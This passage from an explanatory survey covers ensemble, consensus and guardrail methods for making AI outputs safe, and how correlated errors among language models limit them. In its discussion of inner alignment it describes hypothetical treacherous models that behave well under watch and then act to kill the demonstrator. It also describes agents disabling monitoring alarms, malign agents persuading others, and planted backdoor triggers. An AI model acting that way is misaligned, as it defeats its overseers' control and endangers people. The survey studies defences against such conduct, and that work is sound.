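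Those experiments were simulations in which probability distributions based on the outputs of three Qwen models from Alibaba stood in for the safe models, and altered versions of those distributions stood in for the unsafe ones. The "safe rate" is the share of all cases in which the released answer came from a safe model, whatever the answer contained. According to the paper, abstentions lower this rate, so the shares from unsafe models in this table are what remains after subtracting both the safe rate and the abstentions.

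| Setting | Consensus sampling: safe model | No answer | Unsafe model | Reliable version: safe model | Unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models in the minority | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The paper reports this as roughly a fivefold improvement in the safe rate. The reliable version does choose better when it has to answer. Under collusion, 68% of the answers it released came from safe models, compared with only about 9% for consensus sampling. But in the first and last settings, it also about doubled the share of requests that ended with an unsafe model's answer. This may be a good trade for ordinary questions, but it is a bad one if a single malign output can do irreparable damage, because abstaining is then much better than guessing.

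*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also describes a feedback step. If someone later finds that a released answer was unsafe, then on similar tasks the system stops drawing from the model that gave that answer the highest probability. In the simulations, this step identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. It works only if someone can recognise the unsafe answer, which consensus sampling was designed not to require.

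### Tests on fine-tuned models

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary consensus sampling on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they trained two copies of a model to end every answer with a joke, and also trained one copy to begin its answers with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". With up to 64 rounds per request, consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests. Almost every answer began with a word that the other copy would hardly ever have used there, and this harmless difference was enough to block the whole answer.

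In another test, they trained four models to classify short user requests, such as a request to set an alarm. They also trained one to three of them on bad medical advice and the rest on good advice. They allowed 20 rounds.

| Models trained on bad advice | $s$ | Classifications returned | Medical answers returned | Bad medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 326 of 360 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
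| 2 of 4 | 1 | 321 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 325 of 360 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 360 of 360 | 78 of 80 | 1 |

With $s = 1$, the algorithm answered about 90% of the classification requests, which had a fixed output format. It gave no bad medical advice, but only because it answered almost none of the medical questions. With $s = 3$, it answered nearly everything, but the operator had to be right that three of the four models were safe. The three safe models differed only in the random seed used in training, so they probably overlapped much more than models from separate developers would.

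The formal guarantee is almost useless when $s = 3$. The three good models gave bad advice about 4% of the time on average, and multiplying by 20 rounds gives an upper bound of 83% on the method's rate of bad advice. The measured rate was 1 in 80 answers, compared with about 15% expected from picking one of the four models at random. The method therefore helped far more than the bound implies, although 80 answers are a small sample.

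Narang and colleagues prefer to look for agreement at each token instead of over the whole text. Their simplest rule gives each possible next token the smallest probability that any model gives it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. This method always produces an answer. When three of the four models had learned bad advice, 13 of its 80 medical answers were bad, compared with about 43 of 80 for each bad model alone.

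However, the rescaling removes the guarantee. If the models share only 10% of their probability at some token, rescaling makes each remaining option ten times as likely as it is under the model that gives it the lowest probability. Six such tokens in a row could make a malign text a million times as likely as it is under the model least likely to produce it, and the rule has no condition for abstaining.

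A second rule did better, with 3 bad answers out of 80 in the same test. It compares each fine-tuned model with the base model all four were made from. If all four have raised a token's probability, or all four have lowered it, the rule applies the smallest of these changes. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability. Narang and colleagues then trained a new model on the rule's answers. This model gave 2 bad answers out of 80 and runs without the others.

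The rule depends heavily on the base model, which gave bad medical advice in only one of 80 answers. If the base model had a malign tendency, the rule would restore that tendency wherever the four models disagreed.

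## What if the system acts only where all plausible models agree?

An operator using consensus sampling starts with a few finished models and assumes that some are safe. Another approach starts with examples of correct behaviour. The system keeps every model that the examples have not ruled out, and acts only where all of these models agree. If the correct model is among them, the system can't take a bad action, because the correct model would not output it.

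### The unanimity principle

Khani, Rinard and Liang call this the unanimity principle in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016). Their learner translates phrases into formal expressions. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of candidate mappings, and $\mathcal{C}$ the subset that gets every training example right. The learner answers an input only if all mappings in $\mathcal{C}$ agree on the output, and otherwise answers "don't know".

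Suppose the training examples translate "bread" as BREAD, "milk" as MILK and "price of bread" as PRICE BREAD. The examples don't show whether "price" or "of" contributes the symbol PRICE. Both mappings translate "price of milk" as PRICE MILK, so the learner answers. For "milk price", one mapping gives PRICE MILK and the other gives only MILK, so the learner abstains.

If the true mapping is in $\mathcal{M}$, it is also in $\mathcal{C}$, because it gets every example right. A unanimous answer is then always correct. No other rule can answer more inputs without risking a mistake, because wherever the mappings in $\mathcal{C}$ disagree, the examples allow at least two answers. Malign mappings in $\mathcal{C}$, however many there are, can make the learner abstain constantly but cannot make it give a wrong answer.

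In 2017, Christiano listed "ensembling and consensus" as one of three approaches that might make very powerful systems reliable while keeping them competitive. The other two were adversarial training and learning the right model in the first place. In his 2018 list, he replaced consensus with verification, which means proving that a system never misbehaves, and transparency, which means looking inside it. He still thought implicit ensembles such as Bayesian neural networks might include useful techniques, but wrote that he had "become pessimistic enough that it no longer makes the list."

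He didn't explain what had made him more pessimistic. One obvious difficulty is the extra computation. Christiano wanted the share of resources used for safety to shrink towards zero as systems became more powerful, and a system that runs many models at every step is unlikely to achieve that.

### Imitating a person cautiously

The unanimity principle discards a model after one wrong answer. This is too strict for models of people, who may act differently in the same situation on different days. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) adapts the idea to random behaviour. Its imitator takes over a job from a human demonstrator and can ask them to choose the action at any step.

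The imitator starts with a set of policies, each a guess about how the demonstrator behaves, and gives each one a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, it multiplies every policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all those above it.
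2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept policies gives it.
3. It draws an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator.

For example, suppose four policies have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and α is 0.05. The third policy is kept because 9% is more than 0.05 times 99%, and the fourth is dropped because 1% is less than 0.05 times 100%.

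Now suppose that only two policies remain, and that one of them gives a malign action a small probability.

| Action | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.499 | 0.40 |
| Malign action | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | 0.10 |

The imitator never takes the malign action on its own. If it had averaged the two policies with equal weights, it would have taken that action once in 2,000 steps. If the demonstrator follows policy 1, she chooses A 60% of the time when asked, so A happens with probability 0.56 overall and B with probability 0.44.

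We can bound how far the imitator departs from the demonstrator at one step. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the demonstrator would take action $a$, and $u$ the chance that the imitator asks. If the true policy is among those kept, the imitator takes $a$ on its own with probability at most $p(a)$, because it uses the lowest probability on offer. Asking adds $u\,p(a)$, so the total is at most

$$(1+u)\,p(a).$$

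Over $T$ steps these factors multiply. If the chance of asking never exceeds 1%, any outcome over 100 steps is at most $1.01^{100}$, or 2.7, times as likely as with the demonstrator in charge. If the chance of asking stays at 10%, the factor could be nearly 14,000. The guarantee is therefore much stronger once the policies mostly agree. It is also relative to the demonstrator, so if she would do something malign once in 10,000 steps, the imitator might too.

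### What the theorems guarantee

Earlier theory on imitation covered only tasks that restart, such as driving when the driver gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues allow tasks that never restart, with no separate training phase. Their main assumption is that the imitator's set of candidate policies includes the demonstrator's true policy. This set can be infinite and could, for instance, contain every program that computes a policy, with more weight on shorter programs.

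Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true policy. The true policy stays among those kept at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of losing it, the developer has to set $\alpha$ to at most $w/100$. But the developer doesn't know $w$, because that would require already knowing which policy is the true one, and Cohen and colleagues give no general advice on estimating it.

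The theorem on asking bounds the expected sum of the cubes of $u_t$, the chance of asking at step $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} u_t^3\right] \le K, \qquad K = \frac{n}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of possible actions. Because the sum stays finite however long the task lasts, the chance of asking must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking entirely.

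The theorem on unlikely events concerns anything bad that the demonstrator would cause within $T$ steps with probability $p$. It requires that an action has the same effect whoever chose it. The probability that the imitator causes the event, while the true policy stays among those kept, is at most

$$\frac{T^2K}{\left(\ln\dfrac{T^2K}{27p}-3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{T^{2/3}K^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}.$$

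This bound approaches zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly. Even in a very easy case, with two actions, 100 steps, a true policy that starts with half the weight, and α at 0.005, the bound falls below 1, and so rules anything out, only if $p$ is below about $10^{-9230}$. For short tasks, the step-by-step argument gives a much stronger bound. Since $u$ can't exceed 1, no event in 100 steps can become more than $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times as likely. The theorem improves on this only for extremely long tasks, because $2^T$ grows much faster than the theorem's bound.

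Cohen and colleagues think stronger results may be possible, and in their simulation the method did far better than the bounds suggest. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses four yes-or-no features of a restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star, for each of three clients. For each client and feature, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 12 probabilities to learn and $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible policies. A client quits after receiving strong statistical evidence that the choices come from the wrong probabilities.

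In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked about 487 times per run. Clients request a restaurant at three steps in eight, so it asked on about 4% of requests. If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem's bound on the sum of cubes is about $2\times10^{50}$, which is uninformative because the sum can't exceed the number of steps. After 1,000 steps, the remaining policies still gave one combination of features probabilities from 11% to 44%. The imitator chose that combination on its own with probability 11%, so it had to ask more often.

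### How many questions would it have to ask?

Cohen presented the result online as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the danger that training selects a model that has its own goals and predicts well until a critical moment, then acts against its users. Much of the later discussion was about how many questions the imitator would need to ask to stop such models.

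One reader described a hard case with $N$ decisions and $N$ policies, only one of which is right. At one decision, every wrong policy recommends the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one wrong policy classifies the correct action as catastrophic. The decisions all look alike and nobody can identify the dangerous one in advance, so the imitator has to ask every time. The number of questions can therefore grow in proportion to $1/w$, and $w$ may be extremely small.

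Cohen agreed that this could happen but thought it unrealistic for early learning. Most policies are wrong, and one observation might eliminate half of them, so the true policy's weight would at first grow exponentially. Later, the only wrong policies left would be treacherous ones that had predicted perfectly so far. The number of questions would then depend on their weight relative to the true policy's.

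The two disagreed about that ratio. The reader pointed out that if the models take a trillion bits to write down, the honest one could easily be 100 bits longer than a treacherous one. There could then be $2^{100}$ treacherous models with more weight than the honest one. Cohen guessed that the honest model would be shorter, because a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. But, as the reader noted, a program can be shorter than one of its parts if it generates that part from a shorter description.

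Another participant sketched an algorithm that needs fewer questions when the models are deterministic and there are only two actions, 0 and 1. It assumes that all the malign models together have a prior weight of at most $m$, and that the true model has a weight of at least $w$. The algorithm discards every model with a weight below $w$. It then adds up the weight of the remaining models on each side, and acts without asking only if the models are unanimous or if one side leads by more than $m$. In the second case, the same side would win even without the malign models. The number of questions is roughly

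$$\log_2\frac{1}{m}+\frac{m}{w}.$$

The first term covers the early questions. The algorithm asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half the remaining weight. Once only about $m$ of the weight is left, each answer eliminates at least one model of weight $w$ or more, which can happen at most about $m/w$ times. With $m$ at 1 in 1,000 and $w$ at 1 in a million, about 1,010 questions are enough. If $m/w$ is $2^{100}$ or more, which the first reader thought quite possible, the approach is hopeless.

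### Too few models, or too similar ones

Setting α too high means the imitator asks fewer questions, but it can remove the true policy. A commenter on the post imagined 10 billion policies with equal weights, each pursuing a different goal. All of them behave well while the demonstrator is watching, because she would destroy the machine if they didn't. They also all predict the same moment when she will be distracted enough for the machine to kill her. With α at 1 in 10,000, the imitator keeps only 10,000 of the policies, and hers is almost certainly not among them. The 10,000 it keeps all agree on killing her, and once she is dead the imitator can no longer ask her questions.

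With α at 1 in 100 billion, the imitator keeps every policy, including the demonstrator's, so it asks her at the critical moment. Cohen replied that a small enough α makes losing the true policy as unlikely as one wants. Questions have become rare by then, but a treacherous policy still triggers one the moment it departs from the demonstrator's behaviour.

This requires a system that keeps track of every plausible policy. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a single network step by step and, as one critic argued, tends to find whichever model that behaves well in training is easiest to reach. If that model is treacherous, it doesn't help that an honest one was also possible.

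Vanessa Kosoy suggested training a population of networks and checking how well they agree, though without a formal guarantee. The critic replied that networks from the same training process tend to behave very similarly. Another reader doubted that such a population would include anything like the true demonstrator. Cohen accepted that networks might share errors, and claimed only a theoretical solution, for ideal Bayesian reasoning. He also concedes in his paper that the true policy will often not be in the set, since no computer model matches a person exactly.

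The approach also faced practical objections. An imitator can't do much better than the person it copies, so developers may prefer riskier methods that can. Cohen thought developers could alternate imitation with Christiano's capability amplification, but the bounds on risk would then grow with each round. Waiting for an answer may also be unsafe if many systems get stuck at once, for example if every automated controller on a power grid stops to ask for instructions during a storm.

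### Bounding the chance of harm

An agent that has to outperform people can't simply copy them, so it needs a different test. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) let an agent propose any action and use a guardrail to block those that might do harm. The guardrail holds a set of theories about the world, weighted by how well they explain the data, and each theory predicts the probability that an action leads to harm.

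They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule the one who is right. If it always uses the most pessimistic member's estimate, it never underestimates the risk.

Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm, and three theories assess a proposed action as follows.

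| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| 3 | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The weighted average is the sum of the last column, 1.58%, so a guardrail that averaged the theories would allow the action, even though it has an even chance of causing disaster if theory 3 is right.

Bengio and colleagues prove a bound for data that consist of independent samples from one fixed source. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm and uses that theory's prediction. If the data are plentiful enough, this prediction is never below the true risk. To see why, let $\tau^*$ be the true theory, $\tilde\tau$ the chosen one, $P$ the weight and $h$ the predicted harm. By the choice of $\tilde\tau$,

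$$P(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ge P(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*).$$

With enough data, the true theory has the largest weight, so $P(\tau^*)\ge P(\tilde\tau)$ and therefore $h(\tilde\tau)\ge h(\tau^*)$. Before then, the rule can fail. In the table, it picks theory 1 and estimates the risk at 1%, even if theory 3 is true. The proof doesn't establish how much data the operator needs.

An agent's data are also not independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. The guardrail for this case keeps theories by the same rule as the cautious imitator and uses the highest risk any of them predicts. With α at 0.005, it keeps all three of the table's theories, estimates the risk at 50% and blocks the action.

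If α is below $\delta$ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ this estimate is never below the true risk for any action at any step. This is because the inverse of the true theory's weight never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If it never grows that much, the true theory's weight stays above α and the guardrail keeps the theory. For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the operator wants 99% confidence, α has to be below 1 in 100,000.

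The same caution can help when an agent might tamper with its own monitoring. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well until the recording fails. A guardrail with a low enough α probably keeps both theories, so if disabling an alarm is harm under the true theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so.

### Exploding slot machines

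Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, and its average payout depends on which features are valuable, so there are 1,024 theories. The agent favours arms that it expects to pay well, but the machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a threshold, so seeking reward conflicts with staying safe. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls.

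The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to zero, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. If all 1,024 theories start with equal weight, 99% confidence requires α below about 1 in 100,000, which is at the very cautious end. So in this test, the settings with a strong guarantee probably made the agent nearly useless.

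Even when the guardrail used the true theory, the agent often died if the allowed risk was 10% per pull. If the risk is exactly 10% each time, the chance of an explosion in 25 pulls is 93%. To keep the total risk over a million steps to 1%, an operator would have to block any action with a risk above 1 in 100 million. Some plausible theory will probably predict a higher risk than that for almost any useful action. Bengio and colleagues list this excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

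A computer can check 1,024 theories one by one, but a complete theory of the agent's real surroundings would be too large to write down. Bengio and colleagues hope that partial theories will be enough, much as people imagine specific ways a plan could go wrong. They also propose training neural networks to estimate each theory's weight and to find the cautious theories quickly. But neural networks make mistakes, and the agent may learn to propose actions whose risk they underestimate.

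## When do the members of an ensemble fail together?

Majority votes, consensus sampling and cautious guardrails protect against a bad output only if enough members of the ensemble would reject it. The value of an ensemble therefore depends on how often its members fail on the same input, which is usually far more often than if their failures were independent.

### The joint-failure formula

If an operator gives the same input $x$ to one model twice, both outputs are malign with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The chance of this on a random input is the average over all inputs:

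$$P(\text{both malign}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = \varepsilon^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The last step holds because variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. Eckhardt and Lee published this result in 1985 for separately written programs, where $\theta(x)$ is the chance that another programmer's version would fail on $x$.

Joint failures are as rare as $\varepsilon^2$ only if $\theta$ is the same on every input. Suppose instead that $\theta$ is 0.9 on one input in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 on all the others. The average is still about 1 in 10,000:

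$$\varepsilon = 0.0001 \times 0.9 + 0.9999 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.0001.$$

Independent failures would coincide once in 100 million inputs. Here, both outputs are malign with probability $0.0001 \times 0.9^2$, or 0.81 in 10,000, which is 8,100 times as often. If one output is malign, there is an 81% chance that the other is too, because the first failure is strong evidence that the input is bad.

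A majority vote among three samples fails on 97.2% of the bad inputs, so its overall failure rate is 0.97 in 10,000. The formula for independent failures predicts 3 in 100 million. Voting removes almost all the failures on ordinary inputs, but those made up only a tenth of all failures before voting. With more voters, the failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which $\theta$ exceeds one half, which here is 1 in 10,000.

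For two different models, A and B, the variance becomes a covariance, as Littlewood and Rushby (2010) explain in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*:

$$P(\text{both malign}) = \varepsilon_A\,\varepsilon_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. Suppose each model always fails on one input in 10,000 and never on the rest. The models fail together once in 10,000 inputs if they fail on the same ones, and never if they have none of these inputs in common. When two models have the same $\varepsilon$ and variance, their covariance can't exceed that variance, so pairing them is never worse than sampling one of them twice, but it may be no better.

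### Separately written programs

Programs written by people who have never met can fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Software engineers once hoped that such programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 by running separately written versions of one program on the same inputs. Their experiment and later ones showed, as Littlewood and Rushby put it, that engineers cannot assume independence.

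Despite this result, a second version can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby point out that Knight and Leveson's experiments also found considerable benefits on average. Airbus aircraft have used separately designed flight control software for many years, apparently without a critical failure. But an operator who needs a failure rate of 1 in 100 million has to know how reliable one particular pair of programs is, and an average benefit does not indicate that.

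### How often do language models make the same mistake?

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may have more in common than separate programmers do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

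| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

On Helm, agreement between two models was only about 2 percentage points higher if they came from the same company, but about 13 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, agreement was 7 points higher for models from the same company, 8 points higher for models with the same underlying architecture, and 5 points higher for the same increase in accuracy. So an operator who picks the best model from each of several companies may get models that make unusually similar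 mistakes.

These figures don't measure how often two models fail together. Two models that both err on only one question in a million could still choose the same wrong answer every time they both err. A question with one very tempting wrong answer also raises agreement, even if the models reason differently.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

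$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that two models' answers match, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and share a wrong answer on another 0.3%, so they would match on about 81.3%. If they match on 88%, $\kappa$ is 0.36. $\kappa$ is 0 for independent models and higher for models with more similar mistakes.

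They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Some of the trend could come from the tests. For example, if the official answer to a question is wrong, good models that answer it correctly will all be counted as making the same mistake.

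Similarity also matters when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The markers gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). A checker from the same family as the generator is therefore likely to miss some errors that a checker from another family would catch.

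### From pairs to whole ensembles

Correlation limits the benefit of adding members. Suppose each of $N$ members is wrong with probability $e$, and the correlation between any two members' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the share of members that are wrong, as given in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

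If $N$ members have equal variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has the same variance as the average of $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent members. With a correlation of 0.2, 15 models reduce the variance about as much as four independent ones, and no number of models reduces it more than five independent ones would. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) finds that when all pairs are equally correlated, the ensemble's error rate may settle at a fixed level instead of falling to zero.

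For repeated samples from one model, $\rho$ is $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ divided by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. In the example where $\theta$ is 0.9 on one input in 10,000, $\rho$ is 0.81, so any number of samples is worth at most 1.2 independent ones.

The correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole ensemble fails. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and A and B err independently. If C is wrong when A and B are both right or both wrong, and only then, all three are wrong together on a quarter of inputs. If C is instead wrong only when exactly one of A and B is wrong, the three are never all wrong together. In both cases, the errors of every pair are uncorrelated.

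*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and shows that it matters in practice. Chen tested 67 recent models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They all failed together on 5.2% of a set of open-ended maths problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model of their correlations predicted. No vote or other way of choosing among their answers could have got those problems right. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single one unless the system had a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

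A vote can also fail when one of the models has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority answered 84.3% correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. If the models had erred independently and each had been right only 75% of the time, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

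At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A system that abstained unless all 15 agreed would therefore have answered at most 1.6% of them wrongly, whereas the majority was wrong on 15.7%. The strict rule would have left some questions unanswered, perhaps many, but abstention can greatly reduce wrong answers even when errors are strongly correlated.

Several models from one family can also outvote better ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures, five of them from the Qwen2.5-VL family. Voting was right on 86.7% of questions, and the best single model on 86.3%. On 2.5% of questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong, which the paper attributes to shared errors within the family.

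### Resampling, rewording or mixing developers?

An operator can make the members of an ensemble differ by drawing new samples, by rewording the input or by using other companies' models. Drawing new samples takes the least effort, but it protects only against failures caused by chance in sampling.

Giving each voter a different paraphrase can help if the failure depends on one particular wording. Phi-4 answered one of the 25 paraphrases harmfully with probability 0.19. If the probability for each of the other 24 were one in a million, three voters who all received the same randomly chosen paraphrase would produce a harmful majority about 0.4% of the time. If each received a different paraphrase, this would happen only about 5 times in 100 million, because at most one voter could receive the high-risk paraphrase.

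That is close to the best case. Rewording keeps the meaning, so it does not prevent a failure that the meaning triggers. It may also add little variety. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Wu and others that the code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data, and that changing the temperature or the prompt did not solve this.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues provides evidence on mixing models from different developers. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each interviewed its top quarter. If all the firms used one model, they would choose the same applicants and reject the other 75%. When 20 firms used models picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, only $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%, would have got none. Some applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may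 not explain the whole gap. Using several models from one company was only slightly worse than picking from all companies, so most of the benefit came from using more than one model.

These are ordinary errors and judgements, and malign outputs might follow a different pattern. If an attacker bribes one company's engineer to plant a back door, other companies' models should be free of it, so combining models from different developers would help a great deal. It would help much less if the attacker had put the trigger on public web pages that all the companies use for training, or if one company had trained its model on another's outputs.

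### When unanimity is a bad sign

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed in *Too good to be true* that an ensemble's unanimous approval can become less convincing as more members agree. They imagine a test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is wrong 30% of the time, but 1% of pots contain an additive that gives a "British" result 90% of the time, whatever the pot's origin.

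If the two origins are equally likely at first, five British results in a row raise the probability of a British origin to about 95%. After ten it falls to 90%, and after twenty to 62%. A British pot without the additive would give twenty British results in a row only about 0.08% of the time, but a pot with the additive would do so 12% of the time. The long run of agreement is therefore evidence that the pot contains the additive, in which case the test can't tell where it was made.

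The same calculation applies to AI checkers. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are bad, and each checker approves 95% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. Suppose also that one bad output in 1,000 has a flaw that no checker can detect. If ten checkers all approve an output, the formula for independent errors gives a chance of about 2 in a trillion that it is bad. The true chance is 1.7 in 100,000, or 10 million times higher. The true chance is lowest with five approvals, at 1.3 in 100,000, and rises to 4.7 in 100,000 with 30.

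The risk rises only if the checkers often reject good outputs. If they almost always approve good outputs, unanimous approval is normal and the risk levels off. Either way, adding checkers can't bring the risk much below the rate of the flaw that none of them can detect.

Gunn and colleagues give an example of such a floor from cryptography, where programs test whether a number is prime. Each round of a common test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of error to $2^{-128}$. But a single memory fault can make the program accept every number. They estimate the chance of this over a month at about 2.6 in 10 trillion, which is more than $2^{80}$ times the intended error rate. More rounds don't help because the same faulty program runs all of them.

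Gunn and colleagues' most striking claim is that agreement among many witnesses at a police line-up can become almost worthless. A blogger replying in *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince* found this hard to believe and suspected that it depended heavily on an assumption of independence. The model does assume that a biased line-up affects every witness equally and makes them as likely to identify an innocent suspect as a guilty one. Gunn and colleagues note that if a faulty test still discriminates a little, enough results will restore confidence. Their warning is strongest when a common cause, such as a flaw that no checker can see, removes all the information from the votes.

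Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* applies a similar argument to AI agents that oversee each other. Correlated failures very easily produce agreement, which operators take as a sign of reliability.

### Members that influence each other

Members that start out independent can still fail together if one persuades the others. Suppose three agents each turn malign independently in 1 in 10,000 decisions, and a malign agent has a 10% chance of persuading each of the others. The malign agent then persuades at least one other 19% of the time, so a malign majority forms in about 0.57 of every 10,000 decisions. That is 1,900 times the rate without persuasion.

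The operator can reduce this risk by collecting the votes before the agents see each other's answers. But in Christiano's scheme, the discussion that helps aligned agents agree also lets a malign agent try to persuade them.

Separate runs are not always isolated either. The UK AI Security Institute found that agents had reused accounts left by an earlier agent. These agents were not voting, so the incident doesn't measure how an ensemble would fail.

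### Making bad inputs harder to exploit

Voting makes failure more likely on an input where $\theta$ exceeds one half, so something else has to lower $\theta$ first. Christiano's security amplification aims to do this. He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, since a bad input does no harm if nobody finds it.

Each round has to multiply the number of attempts an attacker needs to find a bad input. If that number starts at 1,000 and doubles every round, it reaches about a billion after 20 rounds. If each round only adds another 1,000 attempts, it reaches 21,000.

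His proposed method, meta-execution, divides the input among many copies of the agent so that no copy sees all of it. Suppose the agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Each word goes to a different copy, which answers questions about it. Other copies work with descriptions such as "a sentence made of these words" and ask about its meaning, so together the copies can understand the sentence without any of them reading the phrase.

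A copy might still produce the phrase itself while reasoning. Christiano therefore wanted the copies to behave partly at random, so that an attacker could not reliably steer them into producing it. A bad input would then have only a small, random chance of causing failure on any attempt, which reliability amplification might reduce.

Some weaknesses are harder to avoid in this way. A much cleverer system might construct an argument that persuades people of something false. The copies could check each step separately, and then check whether the sequence of steps should have convinced them. But some arguments might remain convincing however many times the copies repeat this process. Christiano was unsure whether such an argument should count as a flaw.

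The starting system also has to be fairly secure. If it failed on a phrase as common as "one more", its copies would encounter the phrase constantly. The method removes only weaknesses that the system has learned from people, and training can introduce new ones. In a later note, Christiano still considered the basic approach plausible but said it had become clear that meta-execution could not work on its own.

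### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem of covariance by pairing two very different systems, which they call channels. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may have no faults. Either can put the whole system into a safe state, so an accident requires both to fail.

One example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main channel ran about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The second channel was hard-wired and much simpler, so one could plausibly argue that its design had no faults.

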